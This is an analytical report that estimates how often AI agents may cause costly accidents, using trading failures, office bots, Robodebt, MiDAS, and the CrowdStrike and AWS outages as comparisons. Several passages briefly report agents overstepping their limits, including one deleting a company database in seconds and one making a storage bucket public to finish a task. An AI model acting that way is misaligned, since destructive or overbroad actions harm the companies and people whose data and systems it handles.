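The loss estimates in the final reports would be even more useful than the event counts, because they would show what share of disruptions cost more than $1 million or $100 million. However, the SEC can keep them confidential when an organization asks, and its paperwork estimates contain no loss figures. A regulator could set up a similar system for AI agents and publish totals by size of loss without identifying the companies.

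Regulation SCI also does not cover ordinary broker-dealers, the firms most like Knight, under the eCFR definition. In 2023, the SEC proposed adding 23 organizations to the 47 it then covered, including the largest broker-dealers. The SEC estimated that five firms would qualify based on the size of their assets (WilmerHale, *SEC Proposes to Expand Reg SCI*, 2023). It later withdrew the proposal (Proskauer, *SEC Withdraws Fourteen Rule Proposals*), on June 12, 2025 (Marcus, Tropp and colleagues, *SEC Withdraws Gensler-Era Shareholder Proposal Rule*, 2025). The public therefore still does not know how many smaller software failures occur at large brokerages.

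### What carries over to AI agents

The Knight accident closely resembles several agent incidents in how it happened. Knight let its router trade without a person approving each order, much as companies give agents credentials for live systems. The router then repeated a mistake faster than people could diagnose it. Agents can act even faster. Knight's staff had 45 minutes to disconnect the router, whereas an agent deleted the PocketOS database in nine seconds. In both cases, an automatic limit on what the software could do would have been more useful than a person monitoring it.

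Trading accidents also show how risky changes to software can be. Knight's router had worked for years before the faulty release, and the company's attempt to reverse the release increased the losses. An agent's behavior can also change when a company gives it a new tool, rewrites its instructions or switches to a newer model, so years of safe operation before such a change are only limited evidence of how the agent will behave right after it.

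A trading program has a narrower task than a general-purpose agent. An order router can only send, change and cancel orders, which makes its mistakes easier to detect. The SEC pointed out that Knight could have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. There is no equally simple check for an agent that tidies up a company's files, because the correct result depends on what the company wants to keep. General-purpose agents will therefore probably make more kinds of mistakes, and controls designed for one kind may not stop another.

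Trading losses are also easier to discover and sometimes easier to reverse. A firm usually knows within a day what an accident cost, whereas a company may take weeks to notice that an agent has corrupted its records. Exchanges can cancel trades at clearly mistaken prices, which greatly reduced Goldman Sachs's loss in 2013. This helped Knight little, because the exchanges canceled its trades in only six stocks. Backups can similarly undo some of the damage agents do, but they cannot recall a payment or make leaked records private again.

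Unlike most companies that use agents, broker-dealers with market access must also set limits in advance, test them and have the chief executive certify them. The SEC estimates that each broker-dealer spends 160 hours a year complying with these requirements under the Market Access Rule, as well as about $20,500 on hardware and software.

No loss caused by an AI trading agent has yet been large enough to include in the table. The theft from the Grok-linked trading bot was about $200,000, well below the $10 million threshold. In late 2025, the research company Nof1 gave six AI models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives, and four of them lost money. Those losses came from poor investments, so they are little evidence of how often agents send orders that nobody intended.

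The trading record is most useful as a rough starting point for estimating how often agents in general cause costly accidents. Suppose 10,000 companies give agents enough access to lose $10 million in a single accident. At the US broker-dealers' rate of one accident per 1,600 company-years, there would be about six such accidents a year. Weaker controls and less predictable software would raise the number. But few businesses have systems that can spend billions of dollars in an hour, so a typical agent accident should cost much less than a typical trading accident. The figure of 10,000 companies is a guess, and the estimate changes in direct proportion to it.

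## Failures of scripted office automation

Many of the tasks companies now give agents are clerical, such as copying data between systems or checking invoices. They had already automated some of this work with robotic process automation (RPA), software that follows fixed rules to repeat a clerk's clicks and keystrokes. RPA programs, usually called bots, are more like office agents than trading software is, but their failures are harder to count.

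### How bots break

For example, a bot that enters suppliers' invoices into an accounting program follows steps that a developer has recorded or written: open the invoice, copy the total, find the "Amount" box, paste the total and press "Submit". The bot finds the box by its label, its internal name or its position on the screen.

A change to a program's interface, such as reordered buttons or a renamed menu, can break the bot, and *UFO2* (2025) notes that the script can break silently. *Adaptive Automation* (2015), which covers similar scripts for testing software, gives the example of a button that moves by one pixel. Bots also stop for reasons such as a failed login, a missing folder or a full disk. *A systematic literature review on Robotic Process Automation security* (2022) advises programmers to make the bot log the problem and continue with the next item.

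If the "Amount" box disappears from the screen, a bot that pays invoices stops, and the company pays its suppliers late. If a different box takes its place, the bot may type the total into the wrong field and carry on. A new business rule can cause errors even when the screen stays the same. For example, if the company starts requiring approval for invoices above $5,000 instead of $10,000, the bot will keep paying $8,000 invoices without approval until someone edits its rules.

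### The claim that 30 to 50% of projects fail

Articles about robotic process automation often state that 30 to 50% of first projects fail. The figure comes from *Get ready for robots* (2016), a brochure in which the consulting firm EY wrote that it had seen "as many as" that share fail. EY gave no sample size and did not define failure. It also said that companies often hired it after a first attempt had failed, so its consultants probably saw more troubled projects than usual. EY's *Five design principles to help build confidence in robotic process automation implementations* (2019) attributed the same range to "an EY study" and omitted the words "as many as".

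The brochure lists ten common problems, including a missing business case, a poor choice of process and late IT infrastructure. In its worked example, three of them extend a project of 2–4 weeks to 10–15 weeks. The harms it describes are delays and missed savings, and none of the ten problems is a mistaken payment or a lost record.

The figure is therefore not an incident rate. If 1,000 companies start a project and 400 give up before launch, the failure rate is 40%, but any incidents in live use will come from the 600 that launched. A bot that saves as much money as its owners hoped can still cause an incident, such as paying an invoice twice.

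### How often bots break

Surveys of companies that use bots are more informative. In Pega's *Survey* (2019), 87% of 509 decision makers reported bot failures, with 44% reporting a small amount, 37% a moderate amount and 6% quite a large amount. A Forrester survey described in Tricentis' *RPA Reality Check* found that 45% of companies dealt with broken bots at least weekly, and QA Financial adds that a repair usually took a day. In a May 2022 survey for the vendor Robocorp, 69% of respondents had broken bots at least weekly, according to IDM's *Broken Bots challenge RPA users*.

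Pega, Tricentis and Robocorp, like the sponsors of the agent surveys, have products to sell. Their surveys also leave out how many bots each surveyed company runs. One breakage a week is a poor record for a company with two bots, but at a company with 100, each bot would break about once every two years on average.

Most breakages are also far too small to count in an estimate of costly incidents. In the Forrester survey, they mainly led to delayed transactions, poorer customer service and extra manual work. A company with one breakage a week has 52 a year, whereas US broker-dealers had one trading accident costing at least $10 million per 1,600 company-years. If office bots caused losses of that size at the same rate, there would be about 83,000 breakages for each such loss.

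*Towards Discovering Erratic Behavior in Robotic Process Automation with Statistical Process Control* (Průcha, 2023) reports how often 12 real bots completed their cases. Ten had recently gone live, and Průcha chose them because they were causing trouble, so their failure rate is not typical. Their success rates ranged from 19% to 99%, and about 12% of their roughly 4,070 cases failed. A bot that had been running for more than two years completed all of its 400 or so cases. The published success rate for the other established bot, 5%, is probably an error, because Průcha describes that bot as working perfectly. A failed case is not necessarily an incident, because an employee can often finish the work by hand.

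In 2023, the inspector general of the US General Services Administration found that the agency's robotic process automation program did not comply with its own security requirements. This is a reason to expect more incidents, but the finding does not show how often they occur or how much they cost.

A few mistaken payments are large enough to become public. On Christmas Day 2021, a scheduling fault at Santander's British bank duplicated about 75,000 payments by business customers and sent out £130 million of the bank's own money. The bank's loss is the amount it could not recover, which does not appear to be public. Citigroup's accidental payment of nearly $900 million to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon in 2020 is better known, but employees entered and approved it by hand.

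There seems to be no public list of losses from office bots comparable to the one for trading accidents, and the surveys do not give losses in dollars. The available evidence therefore provides no usable base rate for office bot incidents that cost more than $1 million.

### Robodebt and MiDAS

Software can also produce wrong results for years without breaking. Two government systems, Australia's Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS, are well-investigated examples. Neither is strictly RPA, because both compared databases and issued decisions instead of operating other programs' screens as a clerk would. They are still useful comparisons because they applied fixed rules to large numbers of people.

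The Australian government used Robodebt from July 2015 to November 2019 to reclaim welfare payments. The system took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over the period under review and compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight. For example, a person might earn A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lose the job and correctly report no income for the next 13 fortnights while receiving benefits. Averaging assigns that person A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year, so A$13,000 of income appears undeclared. If the person did not provide enough information to explain the difference, the government raised a debt.

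The government later admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts that relied only on averaging. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government had claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of about A$4,100 each, and recovered A$751 million. The resulting class action had about 648,000 members, but officials had calculated the debts of about 202,000 of them from payslips, bank statements and similar evidence, so averaging affected about two-thirds of the group. That share is only a rough error rate, because a person with an unlawful debt may still have owed something.

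The scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the Federal Court of Australia judge found that the scheme's lack of a legal basis had certainly become clear by 2017. Detection therefore took about a year and a half, and the government took almost three more years to stop the scheme. If it raised debts at a steady pace, about A$1.2 billion of the total came after the criticism.

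SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the cost to the government above A$2.4 billion. The A$1.763 billion in debts and the settlements of A$112 million and A$548.5 million add up to almost the same total, so most of the cost appears to be debts that the government had no right to collect. The settlements alone come to about A$660 million, or more than US$400 million. The judge also referred to many documented deaths connected to the debts, so no financial threshold captures the worst of the harm.

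Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The system checked for fraud by comparing claimants' reports with employers' records, and it sometimes spread a person's earnings evenly over a quarter, much as Robodebt did. It then sent the claimant an online questionnaire, often to an account the person no longer checked, and treated a missing reply as evidence of fraud. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefits.

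The agency later reviewed the fraud findings from the 22 months to August 2015. It found that 85% of the 40,195 fully automated findings and 44% of the 22,589 with some employee involvement were wrong, about 44,000 in total. Human involvement may have reduced errors, but the two groups of cases may also have differed in other ways. The error rate per claim was much lower, because most claims never led to a fraud finding. The state refunded about $21 million and agreed in 2022 to pay another $20 million to settle a class action.

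In both systems, the total grew out of many small errors. The loss from this kind of failure is roughly

loss = errors per day × cost per error × days until someone stops the software.

A bot that overpays 500 invoices a day by $20 each loses $10,000 a day. At a large company, nobody may notice, and the loss passes $1 million after 100 days. Comparing payments with contracts every month would limit the loss to about $300,000. Knight Capital lost far more than that in each minute of faulty trading, but its losses grew too quickly to be overlooked.

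Checks only help if the organization acts on what they reveal, and the Australian government failed to do so for almost three years with Robodebt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended giving people a clear way to have automated decisions reviewed, publishing the rules behind those decisions and considering a body to audit them. Each of these measures could help people stop a faulty system sooner.

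### Stopping or improvising

A bot often stops when it reaches a screen its script does not cover. An agent can read the new screen and try to finish the task. *Are LLM Agents the New RPA?* (Průcha, Matoušková and Strnad, 2025) compared the two approaches using the RPA program UiPath and an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4, an older model. The bot completed all 30 runs. The agent completed 9 of 10 runs of a monitoring task and 6 of 10 runs of an invoice task. It often failed the invoice task after opening an office program it did not need.

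Another task used a form whose fields moved in each round. The agent consistently found the right fields, but its only attempt failed because the application froze. The bot also handled the moving fields because its developer could prepare for them. With so few runs, the difference in reliability on the other two tasks was not statistically significant.

In *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026) had a bot and an agent download reports from a medical portal. Each made 456 decisions about whether to download a document. The bot got 5 wrong (1.1%) and the agent 16 (3.5%). The bot's errors were silent, because it sometimes saved the wrong part of a page without stopping. The agent's mistakes were less predictable. It missed five reports in the first round but none a week later with the same patients. The agent used a small, inexpensive model, and the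 experiment did not test changes to the portal's layout, where an agent should have the greatest advantage.

An agent can handle unexpected screens better than a scripted bot and still make more mistakes overall. Suppose a company processes 100,000 invoices a year, and 1% of them lead to an unexpected screen. The bot stops at 950 of these 1,000 screens and makes a wrong entry at the other 50. The agent handles 980 correctly and makes a wrong entry at 20. The bot processes the 99,000 ordinary invoices without error, but if the agent makes a wrong entry on one in 1,000 of them, its total is 119. To match the bot's 50, the agent would have to make a wrong entry on only about one in 3,300 ordinary invoices.

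Replacing the bot would also eliminate the 950 stoppages, so the company would have far fewer failures even as the number of wrong entries more than doubled. Stoppages can be costly too, for example if they delay employees' wages. But a company notices a stoppage sooner than a wrong entry, and usually still has the correct data.

Agent failures should also differ from script failures in severity. A faulty script repeats one mistake, so the affected records are easier to find once someone understands the fault. An agent's mistakes vary more, so employees may have to check each record separately. The agent may also be able to do things that no invoice script does, such as delete a database. Agents are therefore likely to have a heavier tail of losses than bots with the same job, unless the agents' permissions are equally narrow.

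Many companies will use scripts and agents together. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) describes established RPA platforms that have added agents to unattended workflows, where nobody inspects the results between checkpoints. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) points out that errors in such systems can spread through records, approvals and later steps. A script can repeat an agent's unpredictable mistake. For example, if an agent misreads a supplier's bank details and saves them, a script may send every later payment to the wrong account until someone notices.

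## Cloud misconfigurations and outages

Agents that write software or maintain company systems mostly work in the cloud, where a company rents storage and computing power from a provider such as Amazon. Engineers control these systems with short commands, and a wrong one can expose private records or take a service offline within seconds. Engineers' mistakes in the cloud are therefore a close comparison for mistakes by agents with the same permissions. The statistics on these mistakes are also better than those on office bots, because insurers, security firms and data center operators have counted them for years.

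### A storage bucket left public

A misconfiguration is a setting that lets a system do something its owner did not intend. Suppose an engineer needs to send 50,000 customer invoices to an outside accountant. The files are in a bucket, a cloud storage folder with its own rules about who can read it. The accountant's login fails, so the engineer changes the rule from "named users" to "anyone", and the download works. If the engineer forgets to change it back, everything keeps working and nobody complains, but anyone who finds the bucket's address can copy the invoices.

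The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, an annual study by the US telecommunications company Verizon, describes misconfiguration as putting a data store on the internet without appropriate access controls. Security researchers usually find the exposed data and try to warn the owner, but nobody knows how often someone else copied it first. Suppliers with weak passwords or wrong permissions in their cloud accounts took almost eight months to fix half of these problems.

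An agent can make the bucket public with the same command. The cloud provider's software checks whether the credentials permit the command, and an administrator's credentials almost always do. Amazon also attributed the Kiro outage to overly broad permissions. An agent asked to fix a failed download could complete the task by making the bucket public. An engineer might remember a week later that the bucket is still public, but an agent may keep no record of the change once its session ends.

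Developers, system administrators and ordinary users are the employees who most often cause the errors in Verizon's data. There are far more ordinary users, but developers and administrators have access to more data, so their mistakes can do more damage. Coding agents often work with developers' and administrators' credentials.

### What the three annual reports measure

Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches uses cases from police forces, forensic firms, insurers and other contributors. It covers 22,624 breaches from November 2024 to October 2025, and defines a breach as a confirmed disclosure of data to someone without authorization. Errors account for 1,750 of the breaches, or 8%. The three most common errors were sending data to the wrong recipient, misconfiguration and losing data, so misconfiguration makes up only part of the 8%. All but seven of the 1,757 errors in the dataset disclosed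 data, so the report contains almost no information about errors that delete records or cause outages.

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* puts the average cost of a breach at $4.99 million. The sample covers 602 organizations that had a breach between March 2025 and February 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *The Average Cost of a Data Breach Rises to $5 Million*. Human error caused 23% of the breaches and IT failures caused 22%, according to eSecurity Planet's *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*. CyberScoop reported shares of 26% and 23% for the previous year.

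The third report, *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026), covers outages. It comes from the Uptime Institute, which advises and certifies data centers, and draws mainly on surveys of data center operators. Half of 754 operators had an outage with some impact in the previous three years.

| Report | Sample | Share involving error | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon | 22,624 data breaches | Errors caused 8% | Covered in a separate study of insurance claims |
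| IBM | 602 organizations that had a breach | Human error caused 23% | Average of $4.99 million |
| Uptime Institute | Data center operators, 754 for the main question | 92% of those with a significant outage said human error contributed | More than $100,000 for 57% of major outages, more than $1 million for 20% |

The shares in the table range from 8% to 92% largely because the reports count causes differently. Verizon's 8% covers breaches in which an employee's mistake exposed the data directly. In the same dataset, 62% of breaches involved a "human element", a category that includes cases where attackers tricked an employee. The Uptime Institute's 92% includes outages in which human error played only a minor part, and about 30% of operators called human error a major contributor.

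IBM's average cost is also a poor guide to a typical breach. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* uses 69,683 US cyber insurance claims for incidents from January 2019 to October 2025. Among claims with a recorded loss, the median was about $83,000, and one in ten exceeded $920,000. Only 2.5% exceeded $5 million, so IBM's average breach would be among the most expensive claims. IBM may have surveyed larger companies, and insurance claims leave out uninsured losses. But a few very large losses pull any average far above the median. Verizon's claims also average more than $1 million, but the company left that figure out of the study to stop people from quoting it.

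### From a share of breaches to a yearly rate

The share of breaches caused by misconfigurations depends on how many breaches have other causes, so it doesn't measure how likely a company is to have one. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 companies have a breach in a year, two because of misconfigurations and 18 because of attackers. Misconfigurations cause 10% of the breaches, but a company's chance of such a breach is 0.2%. If attackers then cause 36 breaches instead of 18, the share due to misconfigurations falls to about 5%, while the chance stays at 0.2%.

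Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) reports that errors fell from 25% of breaches in the 2024 edition to 12% in 2025 and 8% in 2026. But the number of breaches in the dataset rose from about 12,200 to 22,624 between the last two editions, so the number caused by errors increased from roughly 1,460 to 1,750. That increase may only mean that contributors supplied more cases.

In an appendix to the 2026 report, the risk expert Tony Martin-Vegue warns against reading its percentages as probabilities. A breach enters the data only if someone noticed it, it met the quality criteria and one of Verizon's contributors knew about it. The data also exclude companies that had no breach.

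Converting the share into a rate requires a dataset that includes those companies:

error breaches per company per year = all breaches per company per year × share caused by errors

The insurer Coalition has such a dataset, with more than 100,000 policyholders in five countries. Its claims rate in 2025 was 1.54%, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026). If errors cause the same share of claims as of Verizon's breaches, the rate is

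0.0154 × 0.077 ≈ 0.0012,

or about one error breach per 840 company-years. Larger companies have more claims. The insurer Chubb received about 10 claims per 100 cyber policies from large accounts in 2025, as Insurance Journal (2026) reports, which would raise the rate to about one per 130 company-years.

Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, directly asks enterprises with at least 10 employees whether they had an incident. In 2023, 1.2% of them had an accidental disclosure of confidential data by their own staff, according to EU Reporter. That is ten times the rate calculated from Coalition's claims.

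Most of the difference probably comes from the 8% share. In an earlier edition of the European survey, accidental disclosures affected 1.0% of enterprises and deliberate ones 1.1%, according to Cyprus Shipping News' *22% of EU enterprises had ICT security incidents*. Accidents therefore made up almost half of the total. Using that proportion instead of Verizon's raises the Coalition estimate to about 0.7% a year, much closer to the survey's 1.2%. Small accidents rarely reach Verizon's contributors because a company that emails a spreadsheet to the wrong customer has little reason to call the police or a forensic firm.

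Few of these accidents would cost $1 million. In Verizon's study, 55% of claims had a recorded loss, and about 10% of those losses exceeded $920,000. Multiplying the insured rate of 0.12% by both shares gives roughly one costly error breach per 15,000 company-years. This assumes that errors cost as much as other claims, many of which involve ransomware, so the true rate may be lower. The rate should be much higher for large companies, because they have more claims and their median loss is about seven times that of small businesses.

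Outages are more frequent. In the European survey, 18.0% of enterprises had a service become unavailable in 2023 because of a hardware or software failure, 15 times as many as had an accidental disclosure. The Uptime Institute's survey allows a rough estimate of how often outages are expensive. Half of the operators had an outage in three years, and 28% of those rated their worst one as significant, serious or severe. That is about 106 operators, close to the 94 who estimated a cost. If the cost question covered only this group, the share of operators with an outage above $1 million was

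0.50 × 0.28 × 0.20 = 2.8% over three years,

or about 0.9% a year. If the 20% applied to every operator with an outage, the rate would be about 3.5% a year. Data center operators are not typical companies, and power failures were the leading cause of their outages. Still, even the lower estimate is more than 100 times the rate of costly error breaches, so the main financial risk from agents with administrator access is probably an outage or a deletion, not a leak.

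### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

Part of CrowdStrike's security software for Windows, Falcon, runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. An error in an ordinary program usually closes only that program, but an error in the kernel can crash the whole computer.

CrowdStrike regularly sends its Falcon security software new rules for detecting suspicious behavior. The software reads these rules as data, so the company can send them without releasing a new version of the program. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how one set of rules caused a worldwide outage.

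In February 2024, CrowdStrike added a new type of rule to detect attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to communicate. The type's definition listed 21 pieces of information for a rule to check, but Falcon's code supplied only 20. The mismatch had no effect for five months. The rules CrowdStrike used in testing, and the first ones it sent to customers, accepted any value in the 21st position, so the software never checked it.

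On July 19, CrowdStrike sent two more rules, one of which required a specific value in the 21st position. An automatic checker approved them because it was also written as if the software would supply 21 values. Falcon then tried to read the missing value past the end of its list in memory, which crashed the computer. The update disabled more than 8.5 million Windows machines, according to Vumetric's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* (2024).

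CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many machines crashed each time they started and could not download the fix. Technicians had to repair them individually. About 99% of the Windows machines running Falcon were back online by July 29, ten days after the update.

Several simple measures could have prevented or limited the outage. CrowdStrike has since added a check that the number of values matches, and another that stops the software from reading past the end of the list. It also now releases new rules in stages, starting with a small group of machines. If the faulty rules had first gone to 1% of the 8.5 million machines, about 85,000 would have crashed, and CrowdStrike could have stopped the release there.

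As with Knight Capital's router, the success of earlier rules was weak evidence of safety because none of them had tested the part of the software that failed.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

The AWS outage began in DynamoDB, a database service that many companies and other Amazon services depend on. Programs find DynamoDB through the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into network addresses. The machines that receive DynamoDB's traffic change constantly, so Amazon uses software to keep the addresses up to date.

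Amazon's published account of the outage describes two parts of this software. The Planner regularly writes a new plan listing the machines that should receive traffic. Three separate copies of the Enactor apply these plans, so that updates can continue if one copy fails.

Late on October 19, Pacific time, one Enactor was running unusually slowly in Amazon's Northern Virginia region. The failure then took four steps:

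1. The slow Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, which was true at the time.
2. While it worked through a list of addresses, a second Enactor applied a much newer plan to all of them and started deleting old plans.
3. The slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address and replaced the newer plan with its old one.
4. The second Enactor deleted that old plan, although it was now in use, which removed every machine from the address.

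Programs that looked up DynamoDB in that region found no address. The deletion also left the software unable to apply further plans, so engineers had to restore the address by hand. *When Cyber Meets Concrete*, an article about outage insurance from the consulting firm BRG, similarly describes an empty record that needed manual repair.

The engineers restored the address in a little over two and a half hours, but the wider outage lasted about 14. Amazon's computer rental service had lost contact with many of its physical servers while DynamoDB was down. When the database returned, the service tried to reconnect to all of them at once and fell so far behind that engineers had to intervene again. Donnellan and colleagues say the outage affected thousands of businesses. Amazon turned off the DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the fault.

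Agents that share a system can cause a failure through the order in which they act, even when each one follows its instructions. Suppose one agent lists the unused storage volumes, works on something else for ten minutes and then deletes them. If a second agent has put customer data on one of those volumes in the meantime, the first will delete that data because its list is out of date. Checking again immediately before each deletion would greatly reduce this risk, though some systems would also have to lock the volume during the check.

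### What the two failures cost

Parametrix, which insures businesses against cloud outages, estimated that the CrowdStrike update cost Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft $5.4 billion in direct losses. It expected insurance to cover 10–20% of that, or $540 million to $1.08 billion. CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, put insured losses worldwide at $400 million to $1.5 billion. Delta Air Lines alone reported a loss of about $500 million.

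The estimates for the AWS outage are lower. Parametrix put direct losses to US companies at $500 million to $650 million, while CyberCube's preliminary range for insured losses was $38 million to $581 million. The upper end of CyberCube's range is 15 times the lower end, compared with about four times for CrowdStrike. Such estimates are uncertain partly because many policies cover lost business only after an outage has lasted several hours, so small differences in recovery time can determine whether an insurer pays.

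All of these totals except Delta's are estimates from models and could be far off. Even so, the CrowdStrike failure almost certainly exceeded the $1 billion threshold, and the AWS outage probably cost between $100 million and $1 billion. Neither involved an attacker or an AI agent.

The counting rule matters even more here than it did for the small agent incidents. Parametrix estimated that about a quarter of the Fortune 500 lost money from the CrowdStrike update, with an average loss of roughly $44 million. The failure can therefore be counted as one event above $1 billion or as more than 100 company losses in the tens of millions. An insurer would care about the combined loss because many of its customers depended on the same supplier, while a single company would need to know only its own loss.

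Faulty software from suppliers can cause unusually large losses. In Verizon's study of insurance claims, only 2% of claims fall into a category that combines malicious code in suppliers' software with bugs that cause outages. The median loss in this category was about $253,000, three times the median for all claims, and the top 2.5% of losses exceeded $100 million. Policy limits capped the recorded amounts, so the true losses in those extreme cases were higher.

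### Failures per change

Both failures followed automated changes of a kind that had worked many times before. *Site Reliability Engineering*, a 2016 book by Google engineers on running large systems, reports that roughly 70% of outages came from changes to a live system. Such a change could be a new program version, a different setting or an updated list of addresses.

The Uptime Institute's figures are consistent with a large share of outages following a change, but they do not give that share. Among operators with major IT system or software failures, 51% named configuration or change management as one of the most common causes. For network failures, the figure was 41%. These are percentages of operators, who could each choose up to three causes, not of outages. In the institute's list of ten major outages of 2025, four came from configuration errors or software faults, three from ransomware,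 two from fires and one from a cooling failure. A reasonable estimate is that 40–70% of outages follow a change, with Google's figure more relevant to cloud services and the lower end to companies that run their own data centers.

Agents could greatly increase the number of changes, because they can write and release one in minutes. The effect on outages depends on how often each change fails. If s is the share of outages that currently follow a change, m is the multiple by which changes increase and r is the multiple by which the failure rate per change rises or falls, then

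new outages / old outages = (1 − s) + s × m × r.

The first term covers outages with other causes, such as power failures, and stays constant. The table starts from 100 outages a year and uses Google's share of 70%.

| Number of changes | Failure rate halves | Failure rate stays the same | Failure rate doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 100 | 170 | 310 |
| Triples | 135 | 240 | 450 |
| Rises tenfold | 380 | 730 | 1,430 |

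With a share of 40%, the results are less extreme. If changes triple, there are 120 outages when the failure rate halves, 180 when it stays the same and 300 when it doubles. For any share, the number of outages stays the same only if the failure rate falls by the same factor as the number of changes rises. For example, an agent that fails half as often per change as an engineer but makes ten times as many changes will cause five times as many outages.

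The formula also applies to expensive outages. An estimated 0.9% or so of data center operators have an outage costing more than $1 million each year, based on the Uptime Institute's survey. If the number of changes triples and their failure rate stays the same, that figure would rise to between 1.6% and 2.2%, assuming that expensive outages follow changes as often as cheaper ones do.

The failure rate probably depends on the number of changes. An agent might split one large update into ten small ones, each a tenth as likely to fail, so the number of changes would rise without adding outages. But if agents produce changes faster than engineers can review them, more faulty ones will get through. Companies rarely publish how many changes they make to live systems, so outsiders cannot tell which effect is stronger.

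Past growth in computing did not bring matching growth in outages. The share of operators with an outage in the previous three years fell from 74% in 2020 to 50% in 2025. Under the Poisson model, that is a drop from at least 0.45 outages per operator per year to at least 0.23. The drop is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about changes because much of it may have come from better electrical equipment.

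Losses can also fall while the number of outages rises, if each outage affects fewer systems on average. Suppose a company triples its changes at the same failure rate, but releases each one to 1% of its machines first and catches 90% of the faults there. The average faulty change then reaches about 11% of the machines instead of all of them, so the total number of machines affected falls to about a third, even with three times as many faulty changes. The remaining 10% of faults would still reach every machine, so large outages would become less frequent but no smaller.

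## How large the losses can be

No accident caused by an agent has a documented cost above $1 million, so past agent incidents cannot show how often one will cost $100 million. Forecasters have to use the distribution of losses from older kinds of failure, mainly those that banks and insurers have recorded.

### Why the average misleads

Suppose a company has ten accidents, nine costing $1 million each and one costing $500 million. The average is about $51 million, far from the cost of any of them. If the $500 million accident is missing from the company's records, the average is $1 million. More data usually makes the average more reliable, but when the distribution of losses has a heavy enough tail, a longer record keeps adding losses large enough to change the average again.

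Statisticians often describe such losses with a Pareto distribution, in which the share of losses above an amount x is (x/m)^−a, where m is the smallest loss counted and a is the tail index. A lower index means a heavier tail. Losses above $10 million are a tenth as frequent as losses above $1 million when a is 1, and a fifth as frequent when a is 0.7. At an index of 1 or below, the distribution has an infinite mean, so the average loss in a sample does not converge as the sample grows.

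Many published estimates are in this range. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) reviews a 2004 study of banks' operational losses, meaning losses from failed processes, people and systems or from outside events. The index was between 0.7 and 1.2 across eight lines of business, and below 1 in six of them. The paper also cites estimates of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021), using losses from 2008 to 2020, also found infinite-mean distributions in most business sectors. In the US insurance claims in Verizon's study, 10% of recorded losses exceeded $920,000 and 2.5% exceeded $5 million, which suggests an index of about 0.8.

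Real losses are finite because the world contains a finite amount of money. Chen and Wang defend models with an infinite average loss on the grounds that they often fit the data better. Modelers can also cap losses, as *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) mentions, but the average then depends on the cap they choose. With a Pareto index of 0.7 and a minimum loss of $1 million, the average loss is about $24 million with a cap of $1 billion, $50 million with a cap of $10 billion and $100 million with a cap of $100 billion. The median is $2.7 million in all three cases.

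### From million-dollar losses to billion-dollar losses

The Pareto distribution gives a simple rule for estimating the number of very large losses from the number of smaller ones:

N(x) = N(m) × (x/m)^−a

Suppose agents cause 20 incidents a year with losses above $1 million, and the losses follow a power law. A loss of $100 million is 100 times that threshold, so a tail index of 1 gives 20 / 100 = 0.2 incidents a year above $100 million. A tail index of 0.7 gives 20 / 100^0.7, or about 0.8 a year.

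| Tail index | Incidents a year above $100 million | Incidents a year above $1 billion | Chance of at least one above $1 billion in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.08 | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 15% |

The figure of 20 is an illustration. If the true number is 10, every expected count in the table halves. An error in the index changes the expected count more the further a loss is above the threshold. Lowering the index from 1 to 0.7 multiplies the count by four at $100 million and by eight at $1 billion.

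The Hill estimator is the usual way to estimate the index. It divides each loss by the threshold, averages the logarithms of the results and takes the reciprocal of that average. With a threshold of $10 million, the eight trading accidents listed earlier give an index of 0.43. If the threshold is the smallest of those losses, $32 million, the other seven give 0.74, with a 95% interval from about 0.3 to 1.4, which contains every index in the table.

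Distinguishing an index of 1 from 0.7 takes roughly 40 losses above the threshold. According to Chen and Wang, analysts often use only the largest 1–5% of a sample, because the Pareto shape may not hold for smaller losses. Even at 5%, getting 40 losses would require a record of 800. No public list has close to 800 agent incidents with a stated cost.

Public losses also tend to make the tail seem heavier than it is, because larger losses are more likely to become public. If 5% of incidents above $1 million become public, compared with half of those above $100 million, a true tail index of 1 will look like 0.5.

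A reasonable working range for accidents caused by agents is 0.7 to 1, which covers most of the banking estimates and the rough figure from insurance claims. The cyber estimates are lower, but they include attacks, in which someone may be trying to maximize the loss.

### Simulating a year of losses

Banks have long combined the number of losses with their size. *Implementing Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk* (2009) describes a method that many banks used to calculate the capital they needed under the international Basel II rules. A bank estimates one distribution for the number of losses in a year and another for their size. *Impact of Insurance for Operational Risk* (2010) explains that the bank does this for each line of business and type of event. Later rules replaced the banks' own models with a standard formula for setting capital, but the method is still useful for forecasting.

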